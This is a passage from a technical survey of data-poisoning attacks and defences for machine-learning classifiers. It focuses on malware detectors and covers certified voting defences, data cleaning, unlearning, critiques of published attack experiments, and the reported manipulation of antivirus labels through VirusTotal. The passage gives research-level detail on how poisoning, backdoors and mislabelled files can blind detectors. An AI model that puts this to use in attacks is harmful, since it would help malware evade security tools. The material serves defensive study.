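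The guarantee holds without a filter or a limit on feature values. A benign-labelled file can ruin at most the model trained on its slice, whether its score is 29 or 29 million. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, provided the attacker can't succeed by altering test inputs alone.

### The price in clean accuracy

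Levine and Feizi report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and certifies against a given number of changes. The last column below gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50 percent. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset | Slices | Images per slice | Clean accuracy | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
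|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |

Splitting the training data into more slices allows larger certificates, because a vote among k models can never certify more than k/2 changes, but each model then learns from less data. On MNIST, models trained on 20 images each are right about half the time, yet their combined vote is right 93 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, going from 50 to 250 slices lowers both clean accuracy and the certificate.

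The 509 changes on MNIST are 0.85 percent of the clean training set, while the nine on CIFAR-10 are 0.018 percent. Gradient Canceling, the strongest fixed attack on CIFAR-10 described above, used 1,500 poisoned images and left a ResNet-18 with about 81 percent accuracy. The 50-slice vote reaches only 70 percent without poison. The two experiments used different networks, but on this dataset the defence seems to reduce accuracy more than the attack does.

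Certified accuracy is a conservative estimate for indiscriminate poisoning because it is calculated as if the attacker could use the whole poisoning budget against each test image separately. An indiscriminate attacker has to damage many images with the same poison, so accuracy under a real attack with nine insertions would probably be well above 50 percent.

DPA certifies each input separately, so it can also rule out a local shift of the boundary around a certified input. It protects least near the boundary, where the models are likely to disagree and the winning class's lead in votes is small.

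If the attacker can only flip labels, the models can share all the training images and divide only the labels. A semi-supervised version of DPA learns image features from the whole unlabelled training set, then trains each model on the labels in its own slice. With 1,000 slices, it reaches 89.0 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and predictions on half the test images withstand 392 flips. The equivalent figure for an earlier certified defence by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which averages over random label flips, was 175 flips.

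Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) later improved the certificates modestly in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. Their method raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, with the same clean accuracy as DPA. Another variant, bagging, trains each model on a random sample of the data and gives guarantees that hold with high probability.

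### Exact answers for very small models

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (February 2026) certifies an unmodified training procedure. It writes the attack, the whole training run and the final test as one optimisation problem. Yes-or-no variables record which training examples the attacker changes, and the number changed can't exceed the attacker's budget. Further constraints reproduce every update to the weights, with more yes-or-no variables for whether each hinge loss is positive and how the final model classifies each test input. The solver searches for the permitted changes that cause the most test errors.

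It divides the possible attacks into groups and discards any group that can't do more damage than the best attack found so far. Throughout the search, it keeps that best attack and a proven upper bound on the damage any attack could do. When the attack's damage equals the bound, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the bound is still a valid certificate.

The formulation covers neural networks, but the experiments use only a single linear layer. The training sets contain 80 flowers with four features, 100 artificial points with nine features and 320 diabetes patients with ten features. The solver had one hour on eight processor threads for each problem. On the artificial points, it could prove which label flips were worst only when at most five flips were allowed. There are about 75 million ways to flip five of 100 labels and 1.2 billion ways to flip six.

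The certificate also applies to only one training run, with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples. Its main use for now is to show how loose the bounds from faster methods are. In all of these experiments, earlier methods that bound the effect of poison on each training step could not guarantee any accuracy above zero.

### Checking accuracy on trusted data

Most developers can't compute any of these certificates for the models they use, but they can check accuracy. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, describe a check for a developer who starts with clean data and later collects more. The developer trains with and without the new examples, compares the two models on a clean validation set, and rejects the new examples if they lower accuracy. The check is harder if poison may have been present from the start and nothing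 identifies a clean subset.

Testing new examples one at a time can miss poison that works only in combination. In the detector that averages scores, seven files labelled benign, each with a score of 10, would pass the check individually, but together they would make the detector miss the malicious file with a score of 8. The developer would have to test the seven files as a batch to detect this effect.

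The size of the trusted set limits how small an increase in error the check can detect. A spam filter with a 3 percent error rate makes about 15 mistakes on 500 trusted emails, give or take four. If poisoning raises the error rate to 24 percent, the filter makes about 120 mistakes, which is too many to be chance. If poisoning raises it only to 4 percent, the filter makes about 20, which could easily be chance.

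A local shift of the boundary can escape the check for the same reason. If the attacker affects only 1 percent of emails, the trusted set contains about five of them, and misclassifying all five raises the measured error by one percentage point. Jagielski and colleagues' attack on a subpopulation of CIFAR-10 had this pattern. Measuring accuracy separately for each group of inputs would help, but the developer would need enough trusted examples from the group the attacker chose.

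### Cleaning from verified examples

Trusted examples can also help find poisoned training data. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) assume that an expert has inspected a few training examples and found that some are poisoned. Their default set for CIFAR-10 contains only 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

SAGE first trains a network on a separate image collection to place similar images close together. It then gives every training image outside the verified set a score between 0 and 1. The score is the share of verified images that are poisoned, with each verified image weighted by its similarity to the image being scored. SAGE removes images that score at least 0.5. Training the network takes about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images takes four minutes.

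In every test of targeted poisoning on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, SAGE removed an average of at least 480 of them and less than 2 percent of the training data in total. With SAGE, the attacks succeeded at most 5 percent of the time, compared with up to 100 percent without a defence. Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points. SAGE needs clean examples from every class. When Han and colleagues drew the examples at random, it discarded roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

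Han and colleagues tested targeted poisoning and backdoors, which would pass the check on a validation set. They did not test indiscriminate poisoning. SAGE might do well against the clustered attacks on SVMs, because a single verified example would resemble all its copies. It would probably do badly against scattered label flips, because its score depends only on the image. A picture of a cat would get the same score whether its label was "cat" or "truck".

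SAGE also depends on the expert being right. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 percent of poisoned images with altered features and unchanged labels. An attacker could also make the poisoned images less alike, though this would probably make the attack less effective. Han and colleagues leave that test to later work.

### Removing poison after training

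A developer who finds poison only after training can delete it and retrain from scratch. Machine unlearning tries to reach the same result with less computation. This is already possible for an SVM, because Cauwenberghs and Poggio's method can both add and remove examples exactly. DPA also makes exact removal take less computation, because the developer retrains only the models whose slices contained poison.

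For ordinary neural networks, unlearning is approximate and the results are mostly poor. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) poisoned between 1.5 and 2.5 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set. They told each unlearning method exactly which images to forget and allowed it up to 10 percent of the computation used for the original training. After indiscriminate poisoning, the simplest method, which just continues training on the remaining images, recovered some of the lost accuracy, but retraining from scratch with the same limited computation recovered more. Continued training usually failed to undo targeted poisoning, even when overall accuracy was good, so a recovery in accuracy doesn't show that the effects of targeted poisoning are gone.

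Studies have reported different results on how well unlearning repairs the damage from flipped labels. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) swapped labels between pairs of classes and found that unlearning reduced the damage but never fully removed it. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a large recovery on CIFAR-10 with up to half of the examples poisoned. Its method restricts the weight changes so that they interfere as little as possible with what the network learned from the other data. In *MUBox* (2025), a method of this type failed to maintain test accuracy when the number of flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000, only 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set. The studies used different networks, and a method that works in one setting may not work in another.

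All of these experiments assume that the developer has identified every poisoned example. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tests cases where the developer has found only some of them. When 1 percent of the training set was manipulated and the developer had found 80 percent of the manipulated data, even retraining from scratch without the identified examples failed to remove the harm. However, one unlearning method removed a backdoor when the developer had found only 10 percent of the poisoned data.

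## Experiments on malware detectors

Researchers tested most of the attacks and defences described so far on images, emails and film reviews. Only a few researchers have measured how poisoning without a backdoor affects malware detectors. Their results range from almost no effect to accuracy losses of more than 30 percentage points, largely because they used different poison and measured different things.

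### How a learned detector reaches a verdict

A machine-learning malware detector first turns each file into a list of numbers. Many studies of Windows malware use the format of EMBER, a public dataset from 2018 that covers 1.1 million files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) lists the format's features, which include the file's size, the functions it imports from other software, how often each byte value occurs, and statistics about the text it contains.

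A classifier then computes a score from these features. EMBER's own models use boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and outputs a number. Boosting trains trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs.

The detector flags every file whose score is above a threshold. Most files are harmless, so even a low false positive rate causes many false alarms. At a rate of 1 percent, a company that scans a million harmless files gets 10,000 false alarms. Developers therefore set the threshold so that the detector flags only a small, fixed share of harmless files, and then measure the detection rate, which is the share of malware that scores above the threshold. The original EMBER model detected more than 98.2 percent of malware at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and more than 92.99 percent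 at a rate of 0.1 percent.

Poisoning can reduce the detection rate by lowering the scores of malware or by raising the scores of harmless files. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 0.6 because 1 percent of harmless files score above it. If poisoning changes the detector so that 1 percent of harmless files score above 0.8, the developer has to move the threshold to 0.8 to keep the same false positive rate. Malware that scores between 0.6 and 0.8 then goes undetected, even though its scores haven't changed.

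### Crafted samples against clustering and PDF detection

The earliest of these experiments attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that sorts malware rather than detecting it. Malheur groups programs that behave alike, using records of what each program does in an isolated test environment. Analysts use such groups to identify new malware families and write antivirus signatures. In the attacked configuration, Malheur merges two groups if any member of one is close enough to any member of the other.

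Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014), in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, used this rule to join groups that don't belong together. They placed each poisoned sample between two neighbouring groups to bridge them. To keep the samples realistic, they started from real malware and only added behaviour to it. They assumed the attacker knows the data, the features and the tool's settings.

The main dataset contained 3,131 malware samples from the three years up to August 2009. Half served to calibrate Malheur and half to test the attack. Without poison, Malheur found 40 groups. Injecting 2 percent poison, or about 31 samples, left only five groups, and injecting 5 percent left one. The paper doesn't say whether these percentages refer to the clean or the combined set, but the difference is only a few samples. Samples with randomly added behaviour had no effect, because they were too far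 from the existing groups and formed new ones.

The attack was weaker on 657 samples from 2013, where it never merged all the groups. The measure of damage still reached 250, which Biggio and colleagues interpret as 250 pairs of samples that changed their grouping. But by their formula, the measure is the square root of the number of changed entries in a table of 329 by 329 samples, so a value of 250 would mean that more than half of all pairs changed. They expect such errors to lower detection rates or cause false alarms later, but they didn't measure either.

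*Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* (2018) reports an attack on an actual detector, which counts 114 keywords in the structure of PDF files. Like the 2012 attack on SVMs, it uses gradient ascent, here against three linear models. One of them, LASSO, penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty sets many weights to zero, so training also selects which keywords the detector uses.

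The researchers trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000 and averaged the results over five random draws. Adding 75 crafted points, which made up 20 percent of the combined set, raised LASSO's error from about 2 to 20 percent. The other two models did slightly better. Adding copies of random training files with their labels flipped did much less damage. An attacker who had only a separate sample of 300 files did about as much damage as one who knew the real training set.

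The poison also changed which keywords LASSO weighted most heavily. After a small amount of poisoning, the top keywords overlapped with the original ones no more than two random selections would, with about eight of the top 30 in common.

As in the experiments on handwritten digits, the small training set favours the attacker. The attacker also sets the labels of the crafted points. The researchers did limit the damage by counting each keyword at most 20 times. They note that without such a cap, an attacker could influence training without limit by adding more keywords.

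### Three attackers against Android detectors

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, lowered the accuracy of Android malware detectors by up to 31 percentage points. They trained classifiers on 8,000 harmless and 8,000 malicious Android apps, using 195 features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. They simulated three attackers. The weak attacker knows nothing about the training data and adds random features with false labels. The strong attacker knows the features and can manipulate some of them. The sophisticated attacker can manipulate almost all of them, so that harmless and malicious apps look nearly identical during training.

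The table shows test accuracy. The last column adds KuafuDet, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose.

| Classifier | No attack | Weak | Strong | Sophisticated | Sophisticated, with KuafuDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 94.95% | 93.10% | 72.50% | 64.30% | 89.30% |
| Random forest | 96.35% | 94.80% | 76.40% | 67.85% | 88.85% |
| Nearest neighbours | 95.80% | 94.55% | 84.40% | 72.00% | 90.45% |

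The SVM lost 30.65 percentage points of accuracy under the sophisticated attack, mostly because the share of malware it missed rose from 4.9 to 62.6 percent. Assuming half of the test apps were malicious, the share of harmless apps it flagged rose only from about 5 to 9 percent. This matches the attack's aim of making malware look harmless rather than causing errors of every kind.

Chen and colleagues also attacked SVMs built on the features of three earlier Android detectors. These missed between 69 and 80 percent of malware.

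The strength of these attacks is hard to judge because the paper doesn't give the poisoning budget. It mentions only "thousands" of training samples, which could be anything from about a tenth to most of the training set. The attack also uses a method that other researchers designed to fool models after training, and the paper describes its goal partly as changing how particular apps are classified. Some malware may therefore have been missed because the test apps were disguised rather than because the classifier was poisoned.

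KuafuDet compares training apps with apps far from the decision boundary on either side, and relabels the training apps that look like disguised malware. It recovered 18 to 25 percentage points of accuracy, but it relies on the comparison apps not being poisoned.

### Random label flips on malware data

Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, tested a much simpler attack on a much larger dataset of 75,503 harmless and 140,849 malicious Windows files, with 54 features each. They used 85 percent of the files for training and flipped the labels of a random 10 or 20 percent of each class. The table shows accuracy on the other 15 percent of the files.

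| Model | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 97.42% | 86.59% | 82.15% |
| Logistic regression | 92.33% | 83.26% | 77.58% |
| Linear SVM | 92.03% | 66.99% | 75.39% |
| Random forest | 83.65% | 80.13% | 72.80% |
| Perceptron | 75.39% | 40.16% | 49.37% |
| Linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent | 72.98% | 72.39% | 62.69% |
| Neural network | 71.93% | 83.33% | 76.85% |
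| Decision tree | 59.65% | 51.92% | 40.26% |

Aryal and colleagues conclude that even this basic attack greatly weakens detectors, but several of their figures suggest that something else went wrong. A detector that labeled every file malware would be right about 65 percent of the time, yet the decision tree trained on clean data was right only 59.65 percent of the time. The neural network was more accurate with 10 percent of the labels flipped than with none. The SVM did worse with 10 percent flipped than with 20 percent, which the researchers attribute to the unguided choice of which labels to flip.

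The SVM's training accuracy also suggests a problem other than the poisoning. On clean data, its predictions matched 93.15 percent of the training labels. Flipping 10 percent of the labels would have lowered that figure to about 84.5 percent if the SVM had kept the same rule. The actual figure was 84.75 percent, so the SVM probably still classified the training files much as before. That makes it hard to attribute a 25-point fall in accuracy on test files from the same source to the flips.

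The logistic regression result is doubtful for a different reason. With 54 features and up to 184,000 training files, the model can fit little random noise, and flipping labels at the same rate in both classes leaves the majority label correct. Its accuracy should barely have changed, but it fell to 83.26 percent. That is close to the 83.9 percent an unchanged classifier would score if 10 percent of the test labels were also wrong. Aryal and colleagues state that they did not alter the test data, so the cause is unclear.

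*Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (Bhargava and Stamp, 2025) found far less damage, but on a different task. The models sort 8,054 malware samples into seven families, and the data include no harmless files. Bhargava and Stamp flipped between 10 and 100 percent of the labels within each family. An SVM's accuracy, about 96 percent on clean data, barely changed until more than 60 percent of labels were wrong, and collapsed only above 70 percent. A simple neural network did slightly better.

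The number of classes probably explains much of this tolerance. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the six other families, the correct label remains the most common one in each family until about 86 percent of labels are wrong. With two classes, that limit is 50 percent. Bhargava and Stamp's results therefore don't show that a detector separating malware from harmless files could tolerate 60 percent label flips.

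The two studies also give little guidance on which model to choose. Bhargava and Stamp found that random forests were the least robust, with accuracy falling almost linearly as the share of flipped labels grew. Aryal and colleagues list them among the more robust models, and random forests lost less than one point in the experiments on greyscale images described earlier. Results for boosted trees varied even within one study, where the standard version held up nearly as well as the SVM but two faster versions, XGBoost and LightGBM, did much worse.

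### Altered files with correct labels

In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) tested whether correctly labeled poison can harm a detector. They used automated tools to make malware look harmless and harmless programs look malicious. They added these altered files to the training set of a boosted-tree detector that uses 2,381 EMBER features, and tested it on 200,000 unaltered files.

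The paper doesn't state outright how the researchers labelled the altered files. But these files replaced genuine files of one class while the two classes stayed equal in size, which implies that each altered file kept its true label and that the attack was clean-label poisoning.

The larger experiment used 30,000 training files. The table shows the detection rate at 10 percent contamination.

| False positive rate | Altered benign files | Altered malware | Both |
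|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83.88% | 86.07% | 86.43% |
| 2% | 89.42% | 90.58% | 90.92% |
| 5% | 93.41% | 94.81% | 94.67% |

The paper defines contamination as a share of the whole training set, but its 100 percent setting contains 15,000 altered files out of 30,000. Ten percent therefore appears to mean 1,500 altered files, or 5 percent of the whole training set, when the poison comes from one class.

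The table compares different kinds of poison with each other and has no clean detector as a baseline. Kozák and Jureček show the clean baseline for this experiment only in a graph, without a number. The original EMBER model's 98.2 percent can't serve as the baseline because that model was trained on a much larger dataset.

Altered benign files did more harm than altered malware at every false positive rate, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points. This makes sense because the detector learns from them that features typical of malware can belong to harmless programs, which lowers the scores of real malware. From altered malware, the detector learns that features of harmless programs can be malicious, which raises the scores of harmless files and forces the threshold up.

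The difference may also come from the files' sources. The altered benign files came from a clean Windows installation, while the genuine training files came from EMBER. The tools also had fewer benign programs than malware samples to work on, so the altered benign files probably included more versions of the same programs. Replacing varied files with similar ones could weaken a detector even if the similar files were unaltered. A control run with unaltered files from the same sources would have separated the effect of the alterations from the effect of the files' sources.

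A smaller experiment, with 2,000 training files and poison from one tool at a time, does have a clean baseline. The clean detector caught 62.44 percent of malware at a 1 percent false positive rate. At 10 percent contamination (apparently 100 files), the poisoned detectors caught between 59.58 and 63.84 percent. Four of the 16 did better than the clean detector and one matched it. The average was 61.6 percent for both kinds of poison, less than one point below the baseline. Differences this small could come from the choice of training files, and Kozák and Jureček acknowledge that the weak baseline makes the effects hard to compare.

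Most of the altered files were also designed to fool a neural network rather than boosted trees, so they may have been poorly suited to harming this detector. The experiment gives little evidence that altered files with correct labels do serious harm at this budget.

### Mislabelled malware and a stable F1 score

False labels made a large difference in a May 2026 study by Košťál and Jureček. They simulated a developer who collects new files and labels them with another detector. Any altered malware that the other detector missed entered the training set labeled benign. Attackers might also obtain false labels by exploiting antivirus products, as *Trust Under Siege* (2025) and *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) propose.

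Košťál and Jureček used two malware collections, one sorted by family and the other by type, such as spyware or trojan. On each collection, they trained 99 boosted-tree detectors with EMBER features, one for each combination of nine poisoning budgets (0.1 to 20 percent of the training data) and 11 mislabelling rates (0 to 100 percent). They don't specify whether the budgets are shares of the clean data or of the clean and poisoned data combined, but the difference is negligible for the smallest budgets.

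The experiments measured each detector's evasion rate and F1 score. The evasion rate is the share of altered malware, none of it used in training, that the detector classifies as harmless. The F1 score measures performance on ordinary test files and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged files that are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the detector flags).

On the family collection, the clean detector missed 26.1 percent of altered malware and had an F1 score of 0.9960. A detector trained with a poisoning budget of 0.5 percent and every poisoned file mislabelled missed 92.8 percent, with the same F1 score. None of the 99 detectors had an F1 score below 0.989, even when poison made up 20 percent of the training data.

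The F1 score stayed stable because the ordinary test set contained no altered malware. Even if 1 percent of the malware in the test set had been altered, the rise in the evasion rate would have lowered overall recall by only about 0.7 percentage points.

At small poisoning budgets, the decision boundary therefore moved near the poisoned files and hardly anywhere else. Boosted trees can easily make such a local change because a few extra splits are enough to separate a cluster of mislabelled files from the rest. An attack by Jagielski and colleagues on one subpopulation of images similarly left accuracy on other images nearly unchanged.

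The attack also resembles a backdoor in one way. Nobody chose a trigger, but the same tools altered both the files used for poisoning and the files used to measure evasion, and may have left similar traces in both. An attacker would benefit only by altering new malware in a similar way. The stable F1 score suggests that the poison barely helped ordinary malware evade detection.

In their backdoor study *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020), Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues argue that testing a few files from each malware family is enough to reveal poisoning that hides a whole family. But here the developer would also need a test group of altered malware, because the failure depends on the alteration rather than the family.

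### When the same files strengthen the detector

The same altered files improved the detector when they had correct labels. On the family collection, detectors trained with the added files caught more altered malware than the clean detector at almost every budget when at most 10 percent of those files were mislabelled. When 20 percent or more were mislabelled, they caught less than the clean detector at every budget.

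A strict threshold could explain why 20 percent mislabelling did harm even though most labels were still correct. The reference detector that Košťál and Jureček used to evaluate their altered files flags a file only if it scores above 0.871, which keeps false positives below 0.1 percent. If 80 percent of a group of similar training files are labelled malicious, a detector may give new files like them a score of about 0.8, which is too low to flag. With 90 percent, the score would be about 0.9 and the detector would flag them. The paper gives this threshold only for the reference detector, so the retrained ones may have used another. But in general, a detector tuned for few false alarms can fail long before most labels are false.

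The type collection showed a similar pattern, although the detector was much weaker before poisoning. The clean detector already missed 72.9 percent of altered malware and had an F1 score of 0.9871. Poisoning helped the detector when up to 20 percent of the added files were mislabelled, and in some cases at 30 percent. Higher rates of mislabelling increased evasion further.

The jump from 26.1 to 92.8 percent may not carry over to a good detector. Košťál and Jureček believe that the family detector overfits because its training data contain many similar samples from few families. It caught only 27.5 percent of the malware in the type collection, while the type detector caught 87.7 percent of the malware in the family collection. After the experiment, they also found that some of the altered files were faulty. They expect this had little effect, since the faults mostly produced duplicates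 in the training data.

### Which results are comparable

The table gives one result from each study. Poisoning budgets are shares of the combined set where the study allows that calculation.

| Study | Poisoning budget | Labels of the poison | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | About 2% | None | Clustering | Groups fell from 40 to 5 |
| *Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* | 20% | Set by the attacker | LASSO | Error rose from about 2% to 20% |
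| Chen and colleagues | Not stated | False | SVM | Accuracy fell from 94.95% to 64.30% |
| Aryal and colleagues | 10% | Random flips | Logistic regression | Accuracy fell from 92.33% to 83.26% |
| Bhargava and Stamp | 60% | Random flips | SVM, seven families | Accuracy virtually unchanged |
| Kozák and Jureček | About 5% | Apparently correct | Boosted trees | Detection rate at 1% false positives changed from 62.44% to 59.58–63.84% |
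| Košťál and Jureček | About 0.5% | All false | Boosted trees | Missed altered malware rose from 26.1% to 92.8%, F1 unchanged |

The most reliable comparisons are within a single study, where the data and the measure stay the same. Examples are crafted points versus random flips on the PDF detector, and correct versus false labels in the work of Košťál and Jureček. Ranking the studies by the size of the drop would be misleading, because the rise to 92.8 percent concerns only altered malware, while the PDF detector's 20 percent error covers all files. The two studies of random flips can't be compared directly either, since one has two classes and the other has seven.

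The studies match most closely on altered malware with correct labels. Kozák and Jureček, and separately Košťál and Jureček, added such files to the training data of boosted-tree detectors with EMBER features. In both cases, a budget of about 5 percent had little effect on ordinary detection, though the two studies measured it differently. In the smaller experiment by Kozák and Jureček, the average detection rate fell by less than one point. In the work of Košťál and Jureček, the F1 score on the family collection was 0.9963, compared with 0.9960 on clean data.

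The damage to the PDF detector shows that crafted poison can cause general errors in a small linear model. Košťál and Jureček didn't choose their poison to cause general errors, so their stable F1 scores don't show that boosted trees would resist such an attack. None of the seven studies tests a boosted-tree detector against poison optimised to cause general errors, like the poison that the min-max attack produces for SVMs and Gradient Canceling produces for neural networks.

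## Why malware research has concentrated on backdoors

The missing test of optimised poison on boosted trees is part of a wider gap, because most recent studies of poisoned malware detectors deal with backdoors or with a few chosen files. *Trust Under Siege*, a study of Android malware by Tianwei Lan and colleagues, lists 15 earlier poisoning studies from 2018 to 2025 and records each attacker's aim and abilities. The table counts the entries in this list.

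| | Aimed at overall accuracy | Aimed at chosen files or triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 5 | 10 |
| Published in 2021 or later | 3 | 10 |
| Altered real files, not just feature values | 0 | 7 |
| Kept correct labels on the poison | 0 | 7 |
| Tested an attacker who doesn't know the model | 2 | 9 |

The list leaves out the attacks on malware clustering and on the PDF detector, as well as several backdoor studies, so the two-to-one ratio is only rough. The change over time is clearer. Both studies from before 2021 attacked overall accuracy, while 10 of the 13 since then did not.

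Other overviews show a similar imbalance. The related-work section of *Weaponizing Ground Truth* cites 13 poisoning attacks on malware detectors and mentions backdoors and targeted misclassification, but not overall accuracy. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on backdoors and on evasion, which means disguising a file from a detector that has already been trained. For poisoning in general, Cinà and colleagues cite five other surveys, three of which cover only backdoors. They also note that most of the literature concerns images, although research on poisoning began in security.

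Researchers who wrote about gaps in the literature often meant a different gap. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that nobody had yet investigated whether backdoors work on malware classifiers. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) still thought that backdoors "have not been sufficiently explored". Aryal and colleagues came closer to the subject of this report, complaining that no earlier work had compared several algorithms under poisoning. We therefore infer from the counts that indiscriminate poisoning has been neglected.

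The two backdoor studies reflect researchers' preference for this kind of attack. Severi and colleagues simulated an attacker who puts a trigger in harmless files and lets a security company collect them, so that a detector trained on them later labels malware with the same trigger as harmless. The attack worked on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps.

A backdoor that protects all malware leaves a large trace in the model. One detection method distinguished models with this backdoor from clean ones with a score of 0.919, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Jigsaw Puzzle* therefore introduced a backdoor that protects only one author's malware. In tests on 149,534 Android apps, it evaded all four detection methods, including the one that had exposed the earlier backdoor.

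### What a malware author wants

Severi and colleagues assume that the attacker wants malicious files to look harmless. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang and colleagues add that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's malware but their own. Indiscriminate poisoning suits such an author badly because the weakened detector may still catch the author's own file, and competing criminals benefit as much as the attacker.

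Other attackers could benefit from general errors, especially false alarms. Lan and colleagues point out that false alarms cost antivirus companies money and damage the reputation of developers whose programs are flagged. They also suggest that a state could use false alarms to censor legitimate software. Even a malware author might benefit if false alarms force a vendor to raise its detector's threshold.

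### Sabotage with harmless files

Some evidence suggests that attackers have tried to cause false alarms. Menn (2015), in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, reported for Reuters that two former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company, of tricking competitors' products into flagging harmless files. In the full report, carried in iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, the two anonymous sources said the campaign had run on and off for more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. They said engineers doctored common programs to look infected and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines and shares the results with security companies.

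Kaspersky Lab strongly denied the allegation. The company said it had never run such a campaign and had itself been a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party manipulated its software into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky (2015), called the allegations false in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*.

Kaspersky had openly run a smaller test in 2010. It created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal they were malicious, and within a week and a half as many as 14 other companies declared them dangerous. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported a similar test by Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, which sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told it they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged the files at first, and half of the products did a week later. Dr.Web's chief executive, Boris Sharov, nevertheless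 doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked its rivals.

Several companies received doctored files. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined harmless printer code because it resembled a copy that someone had injected with malicious code. Microsoft's researchers later found thousands of harmless files that had been altered to look malicious. AVG, another antivirus company, received waves of such samples about four times a year for four years. According to iTnews, nobody identified the culprits, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case.

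These incidents are good evidence that somebody wanted to cause false alarms and could use shared data to do so, but weaker evidence of indiscriminate poisoning. The printer case affected a particular file that resembled the doctored copy, which makes it closer to targeted poisoning. It is also unclear whether the affected products had retrained a classifier on the files or matched them against signatures (known fragments of malicious code).

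Security executives told Reuters that false alarms had since become much less of a problem, partly because companies no longer accepted each other's verdicts so readily. AVG's waves stopped after it set up special filters and improved its detection engine.

### Accuracy checks before release

A vendor would probably notice if a new version of its detector suddenly missed a tenth of all malware. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* designs its attack to preserve overall accuracy because an abnormal drop could expose the attack during validation or after release. The risk of discovery has also led researchers to choose smaller targets. It is why Shapira and colleagues hide single files instead of whole malware families, and *Jigsaw Puzzle* uses a narrower backdoor in response to a similar risk.

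Lan and colleagues disagree about the timing, writing that an attack on overall accuracy becomes noticeable only after deployment. Which view is right probably depends on the vendor's test data. A vendor with recent files and trustworthy labels should see the drop before release, but one that takes its test labels from the same source as its training labels may not. For example, if poisoned data has trained a detector to flag a certain kind of harmless installer as malicious, and such installers carry the same false label in the test set, the vendor will count the detector's mistakes as correct verdicts.

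A trustworthy test set can still miss a local shift of the decision boundary. Košťál and Jureček's poisoned detectors kept their F1 scores while missing altered malware. They call this "particularly concerning" because only a specially designed test would reveal the mislabelled training files. But poison that leaves accuracy unchanged on a large, representative test set has failed as indiscriminate poisoning. An attacker who wants general errors can avoid discovery only if the vendor's tests are small, outdated or mislabelled.

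### Who decides the labels

Indiscriminate poisoning also seems to depend heavily on false labels. All five accuracy attacks listed by Lan and colleagues used them, while seven of the ten other attacks did not. In Kozák and Jureček's retraining experiments, altered files with apparently correct labels did little harm.

Severi and colleagues kept the labels of their poisoned files correct because, they wrote, the labels security companies take from antivirus engines would be "impossible for an attacker to control". In September 2026, Xin and colleagues still wrote that strict checks on labels typically restrict attackers to clean-label poisoning. If they are right, this restriction hinders indiscriminate poisoning more than it hinders backdoors.

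Two studies of antivirus labels suggest that the assumption is too strong. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan and colleagues altered harmless Android apps so that antivirus engines would flag them, without changing the features that common detectors compute. They submitted 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, and all came back as malicious, with an average of 13 of 62 engines flagging each one. No engine flagged any of 20,284 apps that the researchers had only unpacked and repacked, so repacking was not the cause.

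The researchers simulated the poisoning to avoid contaminating public data. Because the features don't change, the attack amounts to a one-sided random label flip, with harmless apps relabelled as malicious. They trained on about 32,900 apps and repeated each test on ten random splits of the data. The table shows the average detection rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan are three ways of turning an app into features.

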